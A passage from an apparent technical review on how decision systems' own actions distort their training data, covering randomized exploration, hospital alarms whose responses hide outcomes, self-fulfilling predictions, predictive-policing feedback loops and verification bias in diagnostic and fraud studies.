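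People who had the app still took 489 more steps a day than a comparison group and ate less sodium, though their blood pressure was no lower. Golbus and colleagues suggest that the rest of the app may have produced these changes, or that the messages worked too slowly for the trial to detect. The diet result also relied on people recording their choices. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response may mean someone has lost interest.

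### How much to randomize, and where

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which probabilities give the most accurate estimate of a new policy from weighted data. If the designers know nothing about the policies they will evaluate or how well each option works, they should choose evenly among the options. If they know the target policy but not the success rates, they should collect data by running that policy. If they know both, the best probability for each option is proportional to

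target policy's probability × √(success rate).

Suppose a streaming service can recommend two items, one that users play 90% of the time and one that they play 10% of the time. To evaluate a policy that shows the popular item 90% of the time, the service should show it 96% of the time while collecting data. If the policy shows the popular item only 10% of the time, the service should show it 25% of the time. Successes cause most of the error in a weighted estimate, since failures count as zero whatever their weight, so giving successful options higher probabilities, and therefore lower weights, helps.

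The gains can be large when there are many options. In a simulation with 10,000 items, 1,000 records from a policy that concentrated on ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from even sampling. The target policy also chose ten good items, so the records covered the right options. Douglas and colleagues show that including an option is sure to reduce the error if its probability is high enough to produce about one success in the data. If an option works 10% of the time and the situation comes up 1,000 times, that probability is about 1%.

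These rules minimize statistical error but don't account for the harm done while collecting data. For a payments company, the most informative policy would be to block nothing. A standard result in survey sampling accounts for cost by making each group's sampling rate proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome divided by the square root of the cost per case. If fraud is the only cost and a share f of the charges in a band are fraudulent, the rate should be proportional to √(1 − f). For the three bands above, the rates are in a ratio of about 3.5 to 1.7 to 1, close to the 8%, 4% and 2% in the table.

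Social programs face a similar choice between helping the neediest people and learning whether the help works. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, design lotteries that favor people with greater need. If p is a person's chance of getting help, the number of people required for a given precision is roughly proportional to the average of

1/p + 1/(1 − p).

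If a program gives the needier half of applicants an 80% chance of selection and the rest 20%, it needs about 56% more people than an even lottery to measure its effect as precisely. With chances of 95% and 5%, it needs more than five times as many as an even lottery. On data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Wilder and Welle's designs could often keep 90% of the benefit of targeting the neediest people with less than twice the sample of an even trial. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) extends the approach to waiting lists by randomizing which priority queue an applicant joins.

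### When may a system choose what looks worse?

The ethical case for randomized exceptions depends on four premises:

1. Existing records cannot supply the missing outcomes.
2. Better decisions later will outweigh the expected loss now.
3. The exception does not expose anyone to a harm too serious to impose for other people's benefit.
4. The people who bear the risk have agreed to it or receive compensation, and no group bears an unfair share.

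In payments and automated lending, a fixed cutoff usually means that no one sees how the rejected payments and loans would have turned out. This is less of a problem for bail, because lenient judges already release some people whom stricter judges would detain. A court would get new evidence only from extra releases, so it has no reason to detain people at random to learn more.

The second premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Stripe's example allows 4,000 extra frauds per million charges, so the exceptions break even if a better model raises recall by about 4.4 percentage points. They cost less if the company makes them for only part of the year. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) is skeptical of such reasoning for complex social problems, where statistical learning has serious limits. It also objects that a lender may learn only who repays best, not whether the loans do good.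 Lenders can partly address this by measuring more than repayment, as Karlan and Zinman did when they asked rejected applicants about work and hunger.

Most objections concern the third premise. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) acknowledges that it may be repugnant to give a patient a drug that looks inferior, or to parole someone who seems likely to commit violence, just to gain statistical certainty. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) notes that exploration conflicts with a doctor's duty to treat each patient as well as possible. Both papers reply that refusing to explore can also cause harm and unfairness, because people continue to receive bad decisions that nobody knows are bad. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly argue that holdouts confine the harm to one group when the alternative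 is a worse score for everyone. They concede that this argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score.

The premise leads to different conclusions in the three cases. When Stripe lets a fraudulent payment through, the merchant normally loses the money, but the amount is limited and Stripe could repay it. A bad loan can leave a borrower in lasting debt. Most of the borrowers whom the lender Monedo approved at random in Spain fell at least three months behind on their payments. A lender could make experimental loans small and forgive those that fail, but announcing this in advance would change how people repay. If a court releases someone who then attacks a stranger, no payment can undo the harm.

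Randomising only near the threshold reduces these harms. If the lender gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default, approving an applicant with an 18% chance of default loses 0.8 on average, while approving one with a 40% chance loses 14. Karlan and Zinman's experiment took this approach, giving a second chance only to borderline applicants.

Doctors justify trials in a similar way, by *equipoise*, or genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) gives a strict version, in which nobody should receive a treatment if there is any evidence that it is inferior. That would rule out almost every exception, since a score just past the threshold is some evidence against making one, so a workable standard has to allow small expected losses.

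Exceptions made only near the threshold reveal nothing about people far from it. A lender can move the threshold gradually, approving the next band of applicants if the last one proved profitable. But if its model badly overestimates the risk of a whole group, the lender may never reach them. Giving everyone a very small chance of approval would let the lender detect that error, but would do more harm to those who can't repay.

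Participants in Golbus and colleagues' trial signed consent forms, and HeartSteps users could turn off activity suggestions for up to eight hours. Loan applicants want approval, but they may not know that a lottery decided whether they got it. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues argue that automated experiments on the public raise urgent ethical questions that computer scientists have not answered.

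A lottery gives people with the same score an equal chance, but it can still place more of the burden on one group. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) notes that features relevant to a drug's dose may be correlated with race, so a learning system might experiment more on some racial groups than others. Operators can measure each group's share of the burden and limit it when they set the probabilities. Wilder and Welle's method allows such limits.

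Bail meets the fourth premise least well, because possible victims have not agreed to the risk and nobody can identify them beforehand. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) favors policies that explore, but says decisions made partly by chance need broader debate in criminal justice. The Dane County trial avoided random releases by randomizing whether judges saw a risk score and leaving every decision to them.

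## When responding to an alarm changes the outcome

A hospital alarm that predicts cardiac arrest is useful only if staff can prevent some of the arrests it predicts. When they succeed, the records show an alarm and no arrest, which is also how a false alarm appears. There are four possible cases:

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, and staff respond | The response failed, or it caused the event | The response prevented the event, or the alarm was false |
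| No alarm, and no response | Missed event | Correct silence |

The bottom row is clear as long as staff notice every event, but they may miss events in patients they have no reason to watch. Both cases in the top row are ambiguous because staff did something that could have changed the result.

Let Y(1) be whether a patient has the event if staff respond, and Y(0) whether the patient has it if they don't, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. An alarm is correct if Y(0) = 1, but after a response the hospital records only Y(1). A patient whom the response saved has Y(0) = 1 and a patient who was never in danger has Y(0) = 0, but both have Y(1) = 0, so the hospital records the same outcome for both.

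The missing data here are harder to notice than with selective labels. When a bank refuses a loan, an analyst can see that the repayment record is missing. A hospital that responds to alarms still records an outcome for every patient, so its data look complete. But for patients who got a response, the recorded outcome is what happened after the response, while the model is supposed to predict what would have happened without it.

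### How success teaches an alarm to stay silent

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year, and its alarm sounds for the 100 who share a certain pattern of vital signs. Without a response, 80 of these 100 would have a cardiac arrest, and so would 20 of the other 900. Staff respond to every alarm and prevent 60 of those 80 arrests.

| | If nobody responded | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests after an alarm | 80 | 20 |
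| Arrests without an alarm | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 80% | 20% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Share of silences that were correct | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Staff who respond to the alarm prevent 60 of 80 arrests a year, so its measured precision is a quarter of the true figure. If they prevented all 80, its measured precision would be zero.

Patients are harmed when the hospital retrains the model. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever predicted risk is above 30%. A model trained on last year's records gives the dangerous pattern a risk of 20%, so the alarm doesn't sound for the 100 patients who most need a response. The next year, 80 of them have an arrest instead of 20. Retraining on that year's records brings the alarm back, but the next retraining turns it off again, so the hospital has 60 avoidable arrests every second year.

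Training on all past years slows this cycle. If the records start one year before the alarm was introduced, the average risk for the pattern stays above 30% until the alarm has been in use for five years. In the long run, the alarm is silent in about one year in six. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, reports that retraining on the full history is more robust than updating on recent data alone.

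Routine medical care can mislead a model in the same way. One program trained on pneumonia records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care.

### Evidence from hospital records

The direct evidence for this decay comes from simulations using real patient records. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated clinicians responding to a model's warnings and preventing some of the predicted events. When the share of patients who got an intervention rose by 16 percentage points, measured recall was about 40% too low and measured precision about 65% too low, in relative terms, although the model's real accuracy had not changed.

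Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining. They divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, simulated its use in the next, and then retrained it. They set the alarm to catch 90% of deaths. Even in the mildest version, where only 5% of correct alarms prevented a death, the model's AUC after one retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model that had never affected care. Its specificity, the share of survivors who get no alarm, was 0.27 instead of 0.44. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Performance stabilized after two or three rounds of retraining.

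That is a large effect for so few prevented deaths, and prevention may not be the only cause. The simulation also turned 1% of correct silences into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglect because no alarm sounded. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, it would prevent four or five deaths (5% of correct alarms) and add about four (1% of correct silences). Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages the model even without neglect. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published version of the study reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. The fall from 0.44 to 0.27, about 39%, is at the top of that range.

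An alarm for one condition can also spoil the data for a model of another. In a second simulation, an alarm for kidney injury prevented some of the deaths that the injury would have caused. When half of the correct alarms worked, 185 of the 1,074 deaths disappeared from the data for a later model of mortality, and that model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63.

Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither fully worked. The first was to give the model data on which patients had already had a response, but the model relied too heavily on that data. The second was to drop those patients from the training data. In the invented hospital, that would leave no patients with the dangerous pattern, so the new model could learn nothing about it.

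Retraining is not harmful in itself. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on six years of emergency records and found that retraining it every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The model ran on past records, so its predictions could not have changed whom the hospital admitted.

An alarm in use at a hospital could have a low AUC because it predicts sepsis poorly or because it prevented most of the sepsis it predicted, and it is hard to tell which from the hospital's figures. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm used in hundreds of US hospitals. The alarm had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and sounded in 18% of hospital stays. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites evidence that suggests the alarm is weak. Its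 AUC was 0.87 over all its predictions but only 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on those it made before doctors had ordered a first test or treatment for sepsis. The alarm seems to have been partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

### When a bleak forecast comes true

Acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome or cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. A prediction of readmission prompts follow-up care, which may prevent the readmission and make the prediction *self-negating*. A prediction of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction *self-fulfilling*. Similarly, a lender who predicts that an applicant will default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

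Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to detect because the model still looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom it helps most.

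With invented numbers for 100 patients in each group, the results could be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises because the new rule has widened the gap between the two groups.

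Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens. They assume that patients fall into two groups, that everyone had the same treatment before the new rule, that the hospital treats only one group under it, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats patients with the better outlook and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC can't fall. The new rule is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits from it. Both conditions hold whenever a hospital that used to treat everyone reserves an effective treatment for patients with a good outlook, no matter how accurate the model was before launch.

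In this simple setting, the hospital can still interpret a change in AUC if it knows its old rule and its new one:

| New rule | Hospital used to treat everyone | Hospital used to treat nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with the best outlook | A rise means harm | A rise means benefit |
| Treat patients with the worst outlook | A rise means benefit | A rise means harm |

A falling AUC means opposite things in the two cases. The cardiac-arrest alarm belongs in the bottom right of the table, where a fall is a good sign. A hospital that withdrew the alarm because its AUC fell would lose a tool that saves lives. The table doesn't apply if the old treatment already varied between patients, as it usually does. In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful rules raised the AUC under ordinary conditions, sometimes by more than 0.1.

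A *calibration* check gives more information. A model is calibrated if its predictions match actual rates, so that 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, patients with fast-growing tumors have a predicted survival rate of 40% and an actual rate of 20%, so the check would reveal a change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after launch, the new rule has not affected outcomes, because it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Good calibration after launch is therefore a sign that the model is useless for choosing treatment. Poor calibration may reflect harm, benefit or some unrelated change at the hospital. Many hospitals also recalibrate their models routinely, which removes the evidence.

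*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* shows how retraining can make the error worse. A model estimates a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. When developers retrain the model, its estimate for similar patients falls further below the cutoff.

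Unlike the cardiac-arrest alarm, which switches on and off, this model settles on one answer. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies why retraining tends to settle, assuming that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. But a stable model can still be harmful. This one could accurately predict every year that patients without ECMO will die, and the hospital would never find out how many would have survived with it.

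### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

A response can also distort the records without changing the underlying events. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers add the crimes they discover to the records the software uses to plan the next patrols.

The paper models this with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in neighborhoods A and B. Each day works as follows:

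1. The police department draws a ball at random and puts it back. Red sends the officer to A, and black to B.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate there.
3. If the officer discovers one, the department adds a ball of that neighborhood's color.

If the two neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and chance. With one ball of each color at the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The department can't learn that the crime rates are the same, because whichever neighborhood gets more patrols early on also produces more records.

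If the rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols that go to B approaches 100% in the long run. A patrol is slightly more likely to discover crime in B than in A, and every discovery in B leads to more patrols there.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The neighborhood with the most recorded incidents ended up with all the patrols, both when they paired it with the runner-up and when they paired it with a randomly chosen neighborhood. Based on the estimates, it should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first case and 61.0% in the second.

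Crimes that residents report reduce the error because they do not depend on where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busiest Oakland neighborhood about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7% in one case, and about 66% instead of 61.0% in another. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate.

The proposed correction discards some discovered crimes before they reach the software. The chance of discarding a crime equals the chance that police would patrol that neighborhood. Suppose officers visit neighborhood A on 90 days out of 100 and neighborhood B on 10, and they discover one crime on every visit. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department then discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

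The filter has the same purpose as inverse propensity weighting, which would give each crime in B nine times the weight of one in A. Weighting would use all 100 records, while the filter throws away 82. But the filter works with commercial software that the department can't modify. In simulations with PredPol, a widely used policing program, the filter brought predictions close to the correct shares on average, though they still fluctuated a lot.

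The correction works only if every neighborhood has some chance of being patrolled. It also assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If they stop more people in A than in B for the same behavior, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime in A. The filter would not help the hospital either, because staff there respond to every alarm. Discarding some patients' records would not show what would have happened to the others without a response.

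### Running the alarm silently

In a *silent trial*, the hospital runs the alarm before launch but hides its output from staff. They treat patients as usual, so the alarm can't change what happens. In the invented hospital, a silent year would show 80 arrests after 100 hidden alarms, which is the true precision. (Staff would still treat some patients on their own judgment, so the trial measures risk under usual care.)

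A year-long silent trial measures the alarm's precision to within about 4 percentage points, but if the alarm works, staff miss the chance to prevent 60 arrests. Shortening the trial to three months reduces that number to 15 but widens the margin of error to about 8 points.

The trial's results also go out of date as patients and treatments change, and repeating it would mean switching off an alarm that staff rely on. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that pausing the alarm gives an unbiased evaluation but may leave a whole team without its usual work. A random holdout instead hides the alarm's output for a few randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put those patients at risk once the alarm is part of standard care.

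If a hospital has already run a randomized trial of the response, the control group gives an unbiased test of any model. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens show how to use the treated group as well. Their method estimates, partly from the control group, the risk each treated patient would have had without the response, and weights the treated patients based on that estimate. Averaging the AUC from the two groups can lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. A model that gives high scores to the patients the response helps most will look worse than it is, because the response prevents the events the model predicted. On simulated and real data, the weighted method chose the better model more reliably than using the control group alone.

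### Treating the response as a treatment

A hospital that can't switch off its alarm can estimate how many events the response prevented and add them back. Ansari and colleagues derive the formula

true precision = recorded precision − (effect of the alarm on the event rate) / (share of patients with an alarm).

In the invented hospital, the alarm sounds for 10% of patients and lowers the arrest rate by 6 percentage points, from 10% to 4%. True precision is therefore 20% + 6%/10%, or 80%.

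The −6 is hard to estimate. Ansari and colleagues estimate the average effect of the response on the patients who get it, multiply by the share of patients who get it, and subtract the same product for the period before launch. If the response lowers a patient's risk by 60 percentage points, and 10% of patients get it when none did before launch, the effect is −6 points. But if the hospital estimates the reduction at 40 points, it will get an effect of −4 points and calculate a precision of 60%.

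An error of that kind is likely because sicker patients get more treatment, which makes treatment look less effective than it is. An unobserved confounder can bias this method's estimates, as it does in off-policy evaluation. Adding "had a response" to the model as a feature doesn't solve the problem, because the model often learns to associate treatment with danger and predicts even higher risk for patients whom treatment has made safer.

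In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the corrected estimates stayed close to the true values. The method assumes that the model influences staff only through its alarms and makes one prediction per patient, but many hospital alarms update their predictions every few minutes or hours. The hospital also needs to know which patients got the response. Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to start recording when staff act on a prediction.

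### Adding noise to find feedback

Large software systems may contain feedback that nobody suspects. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that predicts which results are news. It features those results, more people click on them, and the extra clicks raise the next prediction. Engineers could measure the feedback by switching the predictor off, but other programs may depend on the predictor, and it may be unclear what those programs should do without it.

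The paper's method adds a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. The engineers then check whether later predictions are higher for cases that got a positive number. Because the number is unrelated to everything else about the case, only its effect on the earlier prediction could explain such a link. If adding 0.1 today raises tomorrow's prediction by 0.03 on average, 30% of any change in a prediction feeds back into the next one.

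The typical error in that estimate is roughly

natural variation in the next prediction / (size of the noise × √number of cases).

With a natural variation of 0.5, noise of 0.1 and 100,000 cases, the error is about 0.016, so the engineers could easily detect feedback of 0.3. Wager and colleagues tested a more flexible version on search-engine records with artificial feedback added. It roughly recovered the shape of the feedback, but this was not a test on a live system.

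The method shows that predictions affect later predictions, but not whether the effect is good or bad. Also, when an alarm has a cutoff, small amounts of noise change the decision only for patients close to the cutoff. A hospital could compare borderline patients whom the noise pushed above the cutoff with those it pushed below. This would show how the response affects borderline patients but, as with random exceptions near a threshold, not how it affects patients at 80% risk.

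An alarm can predict well and still do no good, such as when staff ignore it or have no effective treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether an alarm helps patients by running a cluster randomized trial, which randomly selects the caregivers who have access to the model. If the invented hospital had the alarm in half its wards, it could expect about 40 arrests per 1,000 patients in those wards and 100 in the others. Comparing these rates doesn't require deciding which alarms were false.

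## Counting silence as success

Staff rarely overlook a cardiac arrest, so a hospital can count the ones its alarm missed. Other misses are much less visible. When a scan misses a slow-growing cancer, or an insurer pays a false claim, nobody may find out for years. On average,

reported misses = true misses × chance that someone notices a miss.

Suppose an alarm misses 100 events a year and staff notice 30% of them, so they record 30. If the hospital then cuts its follow-up visits and staff notice only 15%, the recorded number falls to 15, although the alarm is no better than before. Similarly, 20 recorded misses could mean 25 actual misses if staff notice 80% of them, or 400 if they notice 5%.

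### Three ways to misread silence

Developers who need a label for every case sometimes record unchecked cases as negative, meaning healthy or honest. The recorded rate of positives is then the true rate multiplied by the share of positive cases that someone checked. If 20% of a group of patients are ill and doctors test a quarter of the ill ones, a model trained on these records will estimate the group's risk at 5%. A hospital that treats only patients with an estimated risk above 10% would treat none of them. When a positive label is the reason to act, this error pushes a system toward inaction, most strongly where checks are rare. The error has the opposite effect when a positive label is a reason to hold back, so a lender that recorded its refused applicants as "no default" would lend too much.

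A different error is to give inaction a reward of zero by default. The system then acts whenever the predicted reward for acting is above zero, when it should compare that prediction with v, the true value of inaction. If v is negative, the system acts too rarely, because it does nothing whenever the predicted reward is between v and zero. If v is positive, it acts too often.

Suppose an insurer spends 100 to investigate a claim and loses 1,000 when it pays a false one. If its records show −100 for investigating and zero for paying without investigating, a system trained on them will never investigate. Paying without investigating actually loses 1,000 × p on average, where p is the chance of fraud, so the insurer should investigate when p is above 10%.

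Scoring inaction as zero can also push a system toward acting. In the first HeartSteps trial, people took about 253 steps in the half hour after the app stayed silent and 288 after a suggestion. A system that credited the suggestion with all 288 steps and silence with none would overstate the benefit about eightfold and send suggestions whenever it could. Zero is right if the system measures the value of acting as a difference from inaction, or if inaction is worth nothing, as for a lender with no other use for its money. Designers of an AI assistant face the same choice when they decide how to score silence.

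The remaining error is to treat the absence of complaints as approval. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, so a system should act when p, the chance of a real event, is above 50%. People report a share m of misses and a share f of false alarms. A system that learns only from complaints acts when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f, that is, when p is above f/(f + m).

| False alarms reported | Misses reported | System acts when p is above |
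|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 40% | 5% | 89% |
| 5% | 80% | 6% |

A system that learns from complaints drifts toward whichever decision is less likely to draw a complaint when it is wrong. If both errors are reported equally rarely, the cutoff does not shift. People woken by a false alarm complain, while people whose alarm missed something may never know, so an alarm tuned on complaints becomes too quiet. A bank that relies only on complaints can instead block too many payments, because cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, but a shopper whose legitimate payment failed may use another card without complaining.

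### Why a screening test looks too sensitive

In medical testing, unchecked cases cause verification bias. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 500 people are scanned for cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to everyone with an abnormal scan, and a few people with normal scans have a biopsy anyway.

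| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Biopsy found no cancer | 25 | 35 |

*Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of people with cancer whose scan is abnormal. *Specificity* is the share of people without cancer whose scan is normal. Among those who had a biopsy, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The scan seems to catch nearly every cancer but raise many false alarms.

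Both figures are wrong because three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the cancer rate among biopsied people to everyone with the same scan result:

1. Of the 75 people with abnormal scans who had a biopsy, 50 had cancer. At that rate, about 67 of all 100 have it.
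2. Of the 40 people with normal scans who had a biopsy, 5 had cancer. At that rate, 50 of all 400 have it.
3. The total is about 117 cancers, of which the scan caught 67. Sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.
4. Of the 383 people without cancer, 350 had a normal scan. Specificity is 350/383, or 91%.

The scan actually misses more than four in ten cancers and gives few false positives. The correction, a form of inverse propensity weighting, counts each biopsied person with a normal scan as ten people.

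Labeling everyone without a biopsy as healthy would not have revealed this. Specificity would be 395/445, or 89%, which is nearly right. But sensitivity would still be 50/55, because the only known cancers are those that a biopsy found. The two approaches therefore give the same sensitivity, however many cancers the scan missed. *Systematic effects of patient factors and scanner/protocol factors*, a study of prostate MRI, classed low-risk men without a biopsy as free of significant cancer, then repeated its analysis on the 1,392 men who had one. That check can show whether the assumption distorted specificity, but it can't find cancers among the men it leaves out.

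### When the biopsied are not typical

The correction assumes that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same scan result, the decision to do a biopsy is unrelated to whether they have cancer. That assumption fails if the 40 people with normal scans had a biopsy because of worrying symptoms. Their cancer rate of 12.5% would then be too high to apply to the other 360. If the true rate among those 360 were 5%, there would be 23 missed cancers instead of 50, and sensitivity would be 74%.

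The correction also needs at least some checks on people with negative results. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, applied it to a study in which men had three screening tests for prostate cancer and were advised to have a biopsy if any was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because a computer program had marked something on his MRI. The correction treats him as representative of all 221, although doctors chose him for an unusual reason. It raised the estimated specificity of all three tests but barely changed sensitivity, as expected with almost no evidence about missed cancers. Day and colleagues repeat earlier advice to check a random share of people who test negative.

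A model trained only on tested patients can rank untested ones backward. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* trained three models on ECGs from patients who had catheterization. The models predicted which patients would then get a stent or bypass surgery with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUC for predicting major cardiac events within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

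According to the paper, doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test, so a normal ECG can be associated with disease in the training data. Models trained to recognize kinds of heart attack that usually show on an ECG did much better on untested patients, with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71. Events within 30 days are only indirect evidence of missed disease, but the reversal also appeared in the paper's simulations, where the truth was known. Weighting patients by their chance of being tested prevented the reversal when the weights used the information hidden from the model as well as the ECG, but not when they used the ECG alone.

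### One missed cancer more or less

Even when its assumption holds, the correction depends on very few people. Cronin and Vickers vary the number of cancers found among the 40 people with normal scans who had a biopsy:

| Cancers found in 40 biopsies | Estimated cancers among all 400 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
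| 0 | 0 | 100% |

A single patient can change the estimated sensitivity by 13 percentage points. Finding 5 cancers in 40 biopsies is consistent with a true cancer rate from 4% to 27%, which would put sensitivity between about 38% and 80%.

The bottom row is the most misleading because a perfect score can come from checking too few people. If a share r of people with normal scans have cancer, the chance that n biopsies find no cancer is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n checks with no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

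For 40 biopsies, the upper limit is 3/40, or 7.5%. At that rate, 30 of 400 people would have missed cancers, so sensitivity could be as low as 67/97, or about 69%. To show that sensitivity was at least 90%, the hospital would need to biopsy about 160 people with normal scans and find no cancer.

Published studies have made this mistake. One study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, and the study had no known misses. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one miss would have reduced that sensitivity to 70%. By contrast, a heart-scan study of 14,273 patients had 32 known misses, and finding 40 instead would have lowered its sensitivity only from 65% to 62%.

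Large studies can have the same problem if they check few people. In simulations with 5,000 patients, a true AUC of 0.75 and definitive checks on 10%, the corrected AUC usually fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A fully checked study of about 100 patients would have been as precise. Bootstrapping, a common way to measure uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't help when there are no known misses, because every resample also contains none.

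### A trial that looked behind normal results

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial shows what researchers can find when they check people who tested negative. Doctors normally recommend a prostate biopsy only if a blood test shows a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) or an examination is abnormal. In the trial, researchers recommended one to every man who still had no cancer diagnosis after seven years, whatever his PSA level.

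*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (2005), by Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, analyzed the men who had received a placebo. A PSA cutoff of 4.1 had a specificity of 93.8% but a sensitivity of 20.5%, so it missed about four cancers in five. Lowering the cutoff to 1.1 raised sensitivity to 83.4% but reduced specificity to 38.9%. According to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*, the trial suggested that about 15% of men with a normal examination and a PSA below 4.0 may have prostate cancer.

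An earlier screening study found no cancers among men under 60 with a PSA below 0.9. Cronin and Vickers estimate from the trial's data that well over 100 of those men had cancer.

The trial's figures have limits too. About a third of the men in the analysis never had a biopsy, so some selection remained. Only about a fifth of the cancers with a recorded grade were more aggressive kinds, and PSA was better at detecting these. Some of the "misses" were probably tumors that would never have caused harm, and a doctor might reasonably prefer not to find them.

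### Claims that nobody investigated

Insurers learn that a claim is false only by investigating it. If they record uninvestigated claims as honest, the fraud rate in their data depends on how often they investigate. Suppose 10% of claims of each of two types are false, and investigators examine half of type A but only one in 20 of type B. The records will show fraud in 5% of type A claims and 0.5% of type B. A model trained on them will rate type A ten times as risky as type B, and an insurer that follows the model will investigate type B even less.

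Leaving uninvestigated claims out of the training data avoids that error, but another can remain. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) examine the conditions under which an insurer that chooses which claims to investigate will eventually learn the true pattern of fraud. In their model, the chance that a claim is false depends on a weighted sum of its features, and the insurer updates its estimates of those weights after each investigation.

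They prove two results. One is that the insurer can update its estimates as if it had picked claims at random, even though past results determine which claims it investigates next. This requires the insurer to choose claims using only what is on record, and the recorded features to fully determine each claim's chance of being false. An investigator who acts on an unrecorded hunch can break these conditions.

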